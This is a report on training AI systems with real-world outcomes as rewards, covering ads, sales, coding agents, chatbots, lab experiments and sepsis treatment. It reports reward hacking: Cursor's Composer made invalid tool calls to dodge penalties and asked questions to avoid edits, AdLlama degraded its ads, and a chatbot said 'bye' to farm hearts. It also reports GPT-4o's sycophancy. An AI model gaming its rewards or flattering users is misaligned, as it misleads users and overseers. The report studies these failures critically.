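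Alexander reports a proposal from forecasting researchers to add the other relevant variables to the forecast. In the example, the model would make separate forecasts for a good and a bad economy before the election, and in each case the forecast would be the same whoever won. This adjustment works like separating hard and easy cases, so it fails if an important variable is missing. Ten yes-or-no variables would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, which an AI can make easily, but only one of those combinations will happen. Alexander knows of at least one company that uses something like this method, but doesn't know of any studies of how well it works.

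Researchers can score every branch of a simulated world. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) played eight games of Freeciv, a strategy game about competing civilizations, to turn 60 and then continued each one 1,000 times. They asked 24 language models for forecasts, revealed one fact about what happened next, and asked again. When the fact mattered, the models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. On average, their forecasts were no better after they learned the fact.

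In a second test, of causal prediction, the models forecast how many people would become infected in simulated epidemics if part of the population received a vaccine. Replaying the simulations with the vaccine gave the true distribution. All 23 models that answered every question did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. This test was probably easier than the first, since a vaccine's effect is well understood. Most of the models ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so both tests may understate their abilities. Lee, Merrill and colleagues leave training on such simulations to future work.

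## What happens when the reward is a business metric?

Companies already record clicks, sales and returning customers, so business metrics supply far more outcomes than elections or laboratories can. A company can also fairly easily run a randomized trial to test whether training raised the metric, but finding out whether customers are better off as a result is harder.

### Turning past clicks into a reward

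AdLlama is Meta's model for rewriting ads. Jiang and colleagues trained its reward model on about 7 million of the pairs described earlier, using only human-written texts that had run with the same image and targeting and had at least 2,000 views each. The reward model gives each text a score *r* and estimates the probability that text 1 has the higher click-through rate as

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

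The reward model picked the right text in about 57 per cent of new pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Noise in the labels explains part of this low accuracy. If two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent and get 2,000 views each, the better one will record the higher rate only about 64 per cent of the time. Meta's delivery system also chooses which version of an ad to show, so the two texts may have reached somewhat different people.

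The language model was a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that already imitated curated ads. It rewrote ads, and PPO made high-scoring rewrites more probable. For an original ad *x* and a rewrite *y*, training maximized the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* · KL − *α* · length(*y*).

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The length penalty was necessary because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

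The reward kept rising during training, but the ads eventually became repetitive or irrelevant. This is reward hacking, since the model was exploiting errors in the reward model. To find a version from before the decline, the developers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare samples. AdLlama had a single round of training on old ads, and the clicks on its own ads were not used for further training.

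### What the ten-week test measured

In the randomized comparison with the imitation model, which ran from February to April 2024, nearly 35,000 American advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The 6.7 per cent gain reported earlier (p = 0.0296) was a rise in the click-through rate from about 3.1 to 3.3 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 0.7 to 13 per cent, so its size is quite uncertain.

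Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked AdLlama's suggestions. But the additional variations gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from having more texts rather than better ones.

Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they do not report purchases. If the extra clicks came from less interested people and purchases per click fell by 6.3 per cent, sales would not change. An advertiser who pays per click would then spend more for the same sales. A click shows that the text caught a reader's attention, but not that the reader was glad to have followed the link. Because advertisers compete for the same readers, some of AdLlama's clicks might otherwise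 have gone to other ads.

The trial of a sales agent in *Selling in the Wild* measured revenue per visitor after refunds and cancellations, which is closer to what sellers want. The agent learned partly from 190,000 pairs of sales messages sent at similar points in a conversation. In each pair, one message came before progress towards a sale and the other before the customer stalled or left. The agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 per cent compared with having no agent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.1 to 14.9). Customers returned 4.0 per cent of orders, against 4.1 per cent without the agent, and complaints did not rise either. This is some evidence that the agent did not simply pressure people into buying, although the study's author runs the company that sells the agent.

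The developers had also trained the agent not to invent discounts or product claims. A version without this training did slightly better with simulated customers, scoring 7.13 out of 10 compared with 7.01 for the full version. But it completed only 58 per cent of the tasks that tested whether it followed store policy, while the full version completed 73 per cent.

### Sales that depend on the salesperson

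A model can predict past sales accurately but do little to increase future sales. *SalesLoop* (Zhang, 2026) describes this problem at a Chinese carmaker. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads conversations with potential customers and scores how likely each customer is to buy, but does not write to them. Each day, sales staff prioritize the 10,000 customers with the highest scores. About 1.5 per cent of all potential customers commit to a purchase within 30 days.

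Zhang gives three reasons why good scores on stored data may not lead to more sales:

- Past sales depend partly on how hard the staff tried. A model trained on them may favour people who answer the phone readily over people who are more interested but need more calls.
- Standard accuracy measures cover every customer, but only the top of the list matters. If the model puts the real buyers between 11,000th and 20,000th place, it can look accurate and have no effect on sales.
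- Customers change. The promotions around Chinese New Year alone can shift the number of enquiries by 40 to 60 per cent and bring in more casual browsers.

SalesLoop therefore updates the model every month, using what happened to the customers it ranked. The reward for each customer is

*R* = *y* × 1/log₂(*k* + 1) × (1 − *t*/30),

where *y* is 1 if the customer committed to a purchase and 0 otherwise, *k* is the customer's rank and *t* is the number of days before the purchase. A customer ranked first who commits after three days earns 0.9, and one ranked 1,000th who takes equally long earns 0.09. The system compares the rewards within a batch of 64 customers, much as GRPO compares replies to one prompt, and raises the scores of those with higher rewards.

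Staff effort still affects the reward, even with monthly updates. People near the top of the list get more attention, so they are more likely to buy, and the reward gives their purchases extra weight. A purchase by someone far down the list earns little reward, although it shows the model ranked a buyer too low. The reward for speed also favours people who would have bought without a call.

The live test is better evidence because the company randomly assigned its sales staff to the updated model or to the original one, which stayed fixed. The test lasted 160 days, from December 2025 to June 2026.

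| | Staff in each group | Purchases, fixed model | Purchases, SalesLoop | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Province A | 60 | 2,046 | 2,142 | 4.7% | 0.047 |
| Province B | 80 | 2,441 | 2,653 | 8.7% | 0.002 |

Even if all the staff were equally skilled, chance would typically shift the difference by about 65 purchases in Province A and 71 in Province B. The gain of 96 in Province A could therefore easily be due to chance, despite its p-value, while the gain of 212 in Province B is harder to explain by chance.

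The evidence that the benefit compounds as feedback accumulates is weak. Zhang argues that it does because the largest gains came late in the test. But SalesLoop was 12.5 per cent ahead in Province B in January, and the first full set of 30-day outcomes arrived only near the end of that month. If the first update waited for them, both groups were using the same model for most of January. On stored data, 7.56 per cent of SalesLoop's top 10,000 customers were buyers after one round of feedback, and the share was the same after four.

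### A coding agent that learns from its users

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent, Composer, that edits programmers' files. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trains Composer on users' reactions. Cursor had already done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users accept or reject its suggestions at once (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

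Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version in training, which avoids most of the problems of learning from an older model's outputs. In a live comparison, for which Cursor gives no margins of error, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

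Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The first was to make invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so those failures never counted against Composer. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad outcomes.

Composer's other trick was to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. If the edit has a 40 per cent chance of success, its expected reward is −0.2, so asking has the higher expected reward. Clarifying an ambiguous request is often sensible, but the actual reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, so Composer edited less and less. The developers noticed the decline and changed the reward.

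According to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reward hacking is a greater risk in live training than in simulation, but users are more likely to catch it because they have work to do and notice when the model fails. That is plausible for broken calls and missing edits, but less reassuring for habits that users like, which would raise the reward without causing complaints.

### Quick metrics and slow ones

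In 160 days, Cursor could in principle release 768 versions of Composer, while SalesLoop could complete about five monthly updates. Quick metrics allow more corrections and are easier to trace to a particular output. But they reflect only what the user knows or feels at the time.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1 per cent of its messages. They had found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. They warn that slow signals such as retention can be much harder for a reward model to predict, so they trained one to predict hearts and combined its scores, at different weights, with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

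| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model trained with the highest weight on hearts learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts predicted retention before training, but training a model to get more of them may not improve retention, which is the usual risk of optimizing a surrogate. The published results do not include the effect on retention.

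In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) directly targeted engagement with the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied on paid annotators to judge which replies were more engaging. They predicted whether users would give a thumbs-up or reply within ten minutes, but used these predictions only to select training examples. In week-long randomized tests, seven of eight new models increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. More engagement may mean that people enjoy the characters, or that they find it hard to stop using them.

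These trials are good evidence that training can raise the metric a company chooses, but they provide little evidence about people's longer-term welfare. The returns and complaints in *Selling in the Wild* are the closest measure of it, but they would not capture a purchase that someone regrets and keeps.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update described earlier. The release finished on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

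OpenAI believes that the new reward based on users' ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a candid reply scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering reply scores 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups make up 20 per cent of the combined score, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.58 to 0.50. At 40 per cent, the flattering reply does, at 0.60 to 0.56. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

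OpenAI's tests before release did not reveal the problem. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users had responded well.

A slower metric, how often users came back, did not prevent sycophancy either. The Decoder, citing *The New York Times*, reports that this version won the live tests because users returned more often. People may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so waiting to see whether they return does not correct for flattery. The Decoder also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic, but OpenAI says its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it will block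 a release over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight after the conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that guess. Liang and colleagues developed the delayed ratings described earlier to remove this incentive, and call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main experiment, it worked as follows:

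1. A simulated shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the assistant can see the products' features.
2. The shopper, played by a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, questions the assistant and buys one product or none.
3. The same large model, now simulating the world, shows whether the product meets the requirement.
4. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and chooses the better one. About 10,000 of these comparisons train the assistant.

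The assistant trained on immediate ratings learned from the same kind of comparison but skipped step 3. As its simulated ratings rose during training, the shoppers' actual results got worse.

In the test with 200 people described earlier, Liang and colleagues also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scored 1. The average was 0.43 with the hindsight-trained assistant and −0.16 with the other assistant, whose users would have done better on average by buying nothing. Participants did not spend their own money. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings could not show when advice had wrongly put them off a good product.

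This method can discourage deception even if the simulated world is inaccurate. If the assistant's statements are not an input to the simulated outcome, the assistant gains nothing by making the shopper too optimistic. But errors in the simulation still affect what the assistant learns. If the simulation makes a brand more reliable than it really is, training rewards the assistant for recommending that brand.

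Shopping for a listed feature is also an unusually easy case, because the consequence is already in a table, unlike the effect of a choice of university course on someone's career. Simulated people are unreliable too. *Selling in the Wild* cites a benchmark in which AI sales agents' scores with two different simulated customers had a correlation of only 0.24.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the real user's next message instead of simulation. If someone asks for a yes-or-no answer and then complains that the reply was too long, the model recalculates the probability of each token in that reply with the complaint in context. Tokens that become less probable probably contributed to the mistake, so the model can learn to avoid them. This works for errors that the user notices immediately, but not for those discovered later, such as when a shopper learns that a television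 lacks 8K resolution only after it arrives.

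## Can experimental results train an AI scientist?

Every experimental result takes money, time and materials, while clicks and sales come in as customers use a product. But the experimenter decides what to test, which makes it easier to find out what caused the result.

An AI scientist is a system that repeats a loop in which a model proposes an experiment, a laboratory or computer runs it, an instrument or program measures the result, and the result updates some part of the system. Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, and that evidence of such loops working in biomedicine is still often anecdotal.

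### Three uses of a result

A model can read experimental results in its context (the text it receives as input), as GPT-5 did in the protein experiments of Smith and colleagues. This does not change the model's weights, so a new copy of GPT-5 without the data would do no better than in the first round.

Results can also help choose the next experiment. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on records of past machine learning programs to predict what a new program will produce. A coding agent writes several programs, compares their predicted results and runs only one.

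Finally, researchers can use experimental results to update the weights of the model that makes the proposals. *Functional alignment of protein language models via reinforcement learning* introduces reinforcement learning from experimental feedback (RLXF), which does this for protein design. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a method called LM2LM to train a model to propose better ways of building language models.

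| System | Reads results in context | Chooses the next experiments | Has its weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Ginkgo's laboratory | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | No model |
| RLXF | No model | The trained protein model | The protein model |
| MLE-World | The coding agent | The agent, using predictions | The predictor |
| LM2LM | The predictor and the proposer | The predictor | The proposer |

A laboratory can therefore run a complete experimental loop without changing a language model's weights. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, for example, a robot scientist called Eve now uses language models to study brewer's yeast. It identifies questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the outcomes, according to Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*.

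### Training protein models on measurements

The clearest cases of training on laboratory results involve protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids and can be written as a string of letters. These models learn from natural sequences, so they tend to generate similar ones, whether or not those do what an engineer wants.

RLXF adapts RLHF to use laboratory measurements instead of people's preferences. The developers fit a predictor to sequences whose properties a laboratory has measured. A protein model then writes new sequences, the predictor scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring ones. The laboratory then makes and tests some of the new designs. The developers report better designs in five protein families. For CreiLOV, a fluorescent protein that does not need oxygen, these included the brightest variants reported so far.

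Training on experimental results may not need many new experiments. *Guiding Generative Protein Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a nine-fold improvement over natural epidermal growth factor, a protein that makes cells grow, from fewer than 100 tested designs. Earlier efforts achieved smaller improvements despite screening far more variants.

Researchers can also train a model without a separate reward model. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* describes a loop in which researchers measure a first set of sequences, arrange them in pairs, and train the model to favour the better sequence in each pair. The model then proposes new sequences for the next round. The pairs can also come from archived measurements. *Aligning Protein Language Models to Stability Preferences using 1M+ Experimental Mutant Effects* uses over a million measurements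 of how mutations affect protein stability. Archives that large exist only for properties that many experiments have already measured.

These models write only amino acid sequences. Learning to make CreiLOV brighter does not teach them to plan an experiment on a different subject.

### What GPT-5 achieved in the laboratory

GPT-5 can plan experiments on many subjects. Smith and colleagues report that its best mixture made fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous best of $698. The yield was also 27 per cent higher, at 3.04 grams per litre. OpenAI reports that this took three rounds over two months once GPT-5 had a computer, web access and the paper describing the previous best. All these figures come from the developers, and Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the improved mixture.

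It is hard to tell how much of the gain was due to GPT-5. Cell extract and DNA made up over 90 per cent of the cost of the previous best mixture. The new mixtures contained less of both, but the laboratory's standard procedure set those amounts. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients and found mixtures that gave a high yield despite the smaller amounts. Results improved sharply in the fourth round, but Ginkgo had improved the extract and changed the DNA after the third, just as GPT-5 received its new tools. The cost and yield of the previous best mixture also came from another laboratory's paper, not from a side-by-side test.

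The experiment did provide some evidence about judging proposals in advance. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike.

Including further tests outside the six rounds, the laboratory tried 36,000 mixtures and produced almost 150,000 data points. Smith and colleagues consider this enough to support reinforcement learning.

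Other companies are building laboratories for this purpose. Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025) quotes the launch statement of Periodic Labs, which plans to give AI scientists their own automated laboratories and hopes to discover new superconductors. Its investor a16z describes robots that mix and heat powders, with nature as the reinforcement learning environment. On 1 December 2026, Newsroom America reported that Amazon would commit up to $100 million to a project that gives its researchers access to Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials. None of these announcements reports experimental gains.

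### Replacing most experiments with predictions

Reinforcement learning usually needs tens of thousands of scored outputs. If each score requires an experiment, the cost quickly becomes prohibitive, even when the experiment takes place entirely on a computer. Lin and colleagues therefore use predicted results for most of the rewards. Each proposal changes how a small language model is built or trained, and the result is the change in its loss, which measures how badly it predicts new text. The method works as follows:

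1. The developers run 100 proposals and give the results to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which serves as the predictor.
2. The proposer, an open model with 27 billion weights called Qwen3.8-27B, reads about a task and some earlier results, then writes eight proposals.
3. GPT-6 Sol predicts how much each proposal would reduce the loss. Training makes proposals with above-average predictions more probable.
4. At three points during training, the developers run 31 to 38 of the proposals with the highest predictions and add the real results to the predictor's context.

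Training used about 24,600 proposals but only 200 real runs. A real run cost about $200 on average, so running every proposal would have cost nearly $5 million. The whole procedure, including training, cost $56,100.

Lin and colleagues then tested the proposals with real runs on ten new tasks. Some tasks involved ordinary language models, and others involved diffusion models, which fill in many parts of a text at once instead of writing from left to right.

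| Source of the proposals | Average reduction in loss, ordinary models | Average reduction in loss, diffusion models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −0.75% | −1.25% |
| The same, trained to imitate 114 successful proposals | −2.43% | −1.09% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results in context | 0.46% | 1.49% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 1.28% | 2.15% |

The trained model had the best averages, but its advantage was uneven. On ordinary models, it beat GPT-6 Sol with 300 results from only 51.7 per cent of the starting points. Much of its lead came from one family of models, Qwen3. On another family, NanoChat, its proposals made the models slightly worse on average.

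Ko and colleagues use predictions to save time during a search, not to train the agent. Their predictor has 4 billion weights and was trained on 497,056 past runs. Given a program, it predicts the error messages, training log and score. If the predictor is confident, the agent can use the predicted output and skip the real run. The agent always runs a program that is predicted to set a new best score, because that program might become its final answer.

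Skipping runs this way cut the time spent on real runs by 30 to 40 per cent. Across 17 tasks from past data science contests, the agent's average position was the 45th percentile without the predictor and between the 48th and 55th with it, depending on how it searched. Several of these gains are within the margin of error. Because the predictor needed nearly half a million earlier runs, the method suits organizations that already have large archives.

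### How accurate are the predictions?

Models without such an archive can still predict results better than chance. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 ideas for changing a machine learning program and measured the effect of each. The best of five leading models, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82 per cent of the ideas. Its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Under a simple statistical model, always running the idea it ranked highest would achieve about 70 per cent of the gain from running the best idea, compared with 36 per cent for the weakest of the five, Kimi K3.

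The test may have been easier than real research. Bansal and colleagues requested that half the ideas make the score worse, whereas a researcher chooses among ideas that are all meant to improve it. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The R² for Claude Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

All five models underestimated large effects. Claude Opus 5.5 typically predicted changes about 60 per cent as large as the real ones. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which language models overestimated the effects found in social science experiments. Such errors do little harm if they shrink or enlarge every effect equally, because the ranking of the ideas stays the same. But a correction learned in one field could make predictions worse in another.

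Ko and colleagues' predictor correctly predicted the output of 77.9 per cent of new programs for tasks it had seen in training, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best general model they tested. On three unfamiliar tasks, the figures were 53.3 and 42.1 per cent. The predictor was least reliable at predicting which programs would run out of time, and mistakes about those programs waste the most computing time.

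### How training exploits a predictor's errors

Like any surrogate, a predictor can fail once training exploits its errors. Overrating one proposal in ten matters little at first, but the model may eventually write mostly overrated proposals.

Lin and colleagues observed this when they left the predictor with its original 100 results. It ranked two proposals in the right order 72 per cent of the time early in training, but only 37 per cent of the time by the end. That is worse than chance, so training was reinforcing the worse proposals. When they added new results during training, accuracy stayed between 61 and 69 per cent.

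One error concerned how much text NanoChat models process between weight updates. The predictor predicted that a certain change to this setting would help, but the change usually made the models worse. Without new results, the share of NanoChat proposals containing the change rose from 30 to 79 per cent. In the corrected version, the developers ran seven such proposals at the first check, and five made the model worse. The predictor then began to rate the change poorly, and the share of proposals containing it fell to 8 per cent.

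Testing randomly chosen proposals in real runs, instead of the most highly rated ones, reduced the average gain on ordinary models by more than a third, because random tests can miss the errors that training is about to reinforce. However, a predictor that started with 200 results and received no more did only 13 per cent worse than the full method, so much of the benefit came from having more data and a smaller part from collecting it during training.

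### Faults in laboratory results

Real results can also be misleading because of batch effects, which are differences between measurements that come from when or how a laboratory made them. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the 20-hour incubation sometimes stretched to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy, and some plates were incubated for only six hours, with shaking. If a new batch of cell extract raises every yield from 0.20 to 0.26 grams per litre, rewarding the raw yield credits whichever ingredients the model was trying that week. The usual remedy is to include a standard mixture on every plate and reward the difference between each mixture's yield and the standard's.

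Confounding can also occur within a batch. In the last round, mixtures containing spermidine, a cheap additive, had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine and may have added it mostly to those that were already promising. Adding spermidine to a random half of the mixtures would show whether it caused the difference. Smith and colleagues describe GPT-5's explanations as plausible but in need of further experiments.

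Some failed runs give no information about the hypothesis. GPT-5 made an error in converting units, so every well on the plate received only glucose and ribose, and no protein formed. Counting those zeros as results would train a model to avoid the intended mixtures, which were never tested. Discarding every failure is also risky, because a model can then escape a bad score by making the run fail, as Cursor's Composer did with invalid tool calls. A developer needs to separate faults in the equipment, which should not affect the reward, from faults in the proposal, which should. LM2LM gives the lowest possible reward to proposals that cannot be carried out.

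Published archives have a different fault, because researchers often do not publish negative results. Suppose 100 laboratories test an additive that does nothing, and five see an improvement by chance. If only those five publish, a model trained on the literature will learn from five successes and no failures. Periodic Labs gives this as one reason for running its own experiments. Ko and colleagues kept failed runs, which made up 59 per cent of their training data, because a predictor that had seen only successes would be least accurate on faulty programs. LM2LM's comparison with imitating successes is only weak evidence for keeping failures, because imitating all 300 proposals, including the failures, also made the model worse on ordinary language models.

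Finally, an assay (a laboratory test) may measure something other than the goal. Smith and colleagues screened mixtures in small wells, where less oxygen reaches the reaction than in a tube. Of six leading mixtures, the one with the lowest yield in wells, 0.29 grams per litre, had the joint highest yield in tubes, 3.04 grams per litre. The one with the highest yield in wells came fifth in tubes. When they tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins, a standard laboratory test could detect only six of them. A model trained on the fluorescence of one protein in small wells could therefore learn to increase that fluorescence without learning which mixtures work in tubes or for other proteins.

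The gap can be wider when a calculation replaces the assay. In *Discovering Out-of-Distribution Superconductors via Reinforcement Learning and Model Merging*, Tung, Gunn and colleagues (2026) reward a model using the predicted rather than measured temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. Such a reward can miss whether the material can be made. In Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, all seven language models tested found new materials that looked promising in calculations, averaging 1.3 to 4 per run. Only one model found a material with a plausible way to make it, and it found only one such material.

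### More candidates or more repeats?

Each of Smith and colleagues' plates could hold 78 mixtures in four wells each, or 312 wells in all. A laboratory could use those wells to test more mixtures once or fewer mixtures several times, and the better choice depends on how noisy the measurements are. When the project began, measurements from wells containing the same mixture often had a standard deviation of more than 40 per cent of their average. Better liquid handling reduced the typical figure to 17 per cent.

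Suppose the true yields of the proposed mixtures follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 per cent of the average. The laboratory picks the mixture with the best measured yield. Its true yield will exceed the average by an expected

*m* × *s*² / √(*s*² + *e*²/*r*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true yields, *e* is the noise in one well, *r* is the number of wells per mixture, and *m* is how many standard deviations above average the best of that many mixtures tends to be. For 312 mixtures *m* is 2.89, and for 39 it is 2.15.

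| Plan for 312 wells | True gain with 17% noise | True gain with 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 312 mixtures, one well each | 44% | 26% |
| 156 mixtures, two wells each | 46% | 31% |
| 78 mixtures, four wells each | 45% | 34% |
| 39 mixtures, eight wells each | 41% | 35% |

The laboratory does best with two wells per mixture when there is little noise, but eight is better when there is a lot. Noise also makes the winning mixture look better than it is. If the laboratory tests 312 mixtures once each with 40 per cent noise, the winner will appear to be about 129 per cent above average, although its true advantage is only 26 per cent. A second round that retests the leading mixtures would correct this but would take another day.

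Repeat measurements usually matter less when researchers use the results to train a model rather than to pick the best candidate, because errors in many single measurements tend to average out. Repeats on one plate cannot reveal a batch effect, because they share the same extract and incubation.

Repeating an experiment can't show whether its result applies to other tasks. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, a change to how a model processes nearby words reduced the loss by 1.43 per cent on a training task. After the predictor received this one result, training made the change more common. It eventually appeared in 53 per cent of proposals for new tasks in the same model family, where it did harm on average. The original improvement was much larger than the usual variation between identical runs, so repeating the experiment would probably have confirmed it, and a test on a second task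 would have been more useful.

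## Can patient outcomes train a medical AI?

Researchers who want an AI to learn treatment from outcomes usually start with the records of patients whom clinicians have already treated, because a hospital can't go back and repeat a patient's care with a different treatment.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It is not a language model but a table that gives one recommended treatment for each state a patient can be in. The developers built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions for sepsis at an American teaching hospital:

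1. They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 states, each containing similar patients.
3. There were 25 possible treatments, combining five dose levels of intravenous fluids with five of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For each state, the developers used the records to estimate where each treatment tended to lead.
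4. Survival to 90 days earned a reward of 100 and death a penalty of 100. An algorithm then found the treatment with the highest expected reward in every state, taking later treatments into account.

Komorowski and colleagues estimated the AI Clinician's performance from records of 79,073 admissions at other hospitals, without using it on any patient. They used death in hospital as the outcome because 90-day survival was not available. Their method was a form of inverse-propensity weighting, which relies on patients whose doctors happened to choose the treatment the AI Clinician recommends. The estimated value was 56.9 for the clinicians' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's.

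If a share *m* of patients die, the average reward is about 100 − 200*m*. A value of 84.5 implies that just under 8 per cent would die, less than half of the 16.4 per cent who died in those hospitals. Attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths, so such a large improvement from adjusting the doses of existing treatments would be surprising.

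### Why the estimate was unreliable

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had already shown how such estimates go wrong. Three of the AI Clinician's developers worked on it, and it used a very similar policy and data from the same hospital. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step, so the estimate depended on them alone. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour steps compared with 13 for all patients, because each further step gives doctors another chance to depart from the policy. Even a policy of always giving the treatment that doctors chose most often matched only 167 patients.

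Confounding made the problem worse, because sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often. One of the estimates Gottesman and colleagues tried ranked never giving fluids or vasopressors as the best policy, because the only patients whose treatment matched it were those well enough to need neither. Their trained policies also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that hardly anyone had tried.

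As further evidence, Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. The pattern arose mostly because patients on high doses were sicker.

The recommendations could also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues clustered patients into 100 states and repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26 per cent of treatments.

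A 2019 critique by Jeter and colleagues included a similar finding about the no-treatment policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the critics had used a different model and a small part of the data. They added that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it could not simply have learned to avoid treatment. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the treatment it recommended. This threshold rules out the strangest recommendations, but a treatment given to one patient in 20 still provides few complete stays to learn from. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

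### Smaller decisions and harder tests

Gottesman and colleagues recommended evaluating only policies close to current practice and always checking how many patients an estimate depends on. One way to follow this advice is to study a single decision. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to decide when patients already receiving one vasopressor should start a second, vasopressin. The study, known as OVISS, covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals.

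The model would have recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31 per cent, according to a summary by Lesnick. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), but they may have differed from the other patients in other ways. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, uses the study to explain the E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to account for a result. The E-value here is 1.46, so a factor associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole benefit. An unrecorded difference in how ill patients were could plausibly be that strong.

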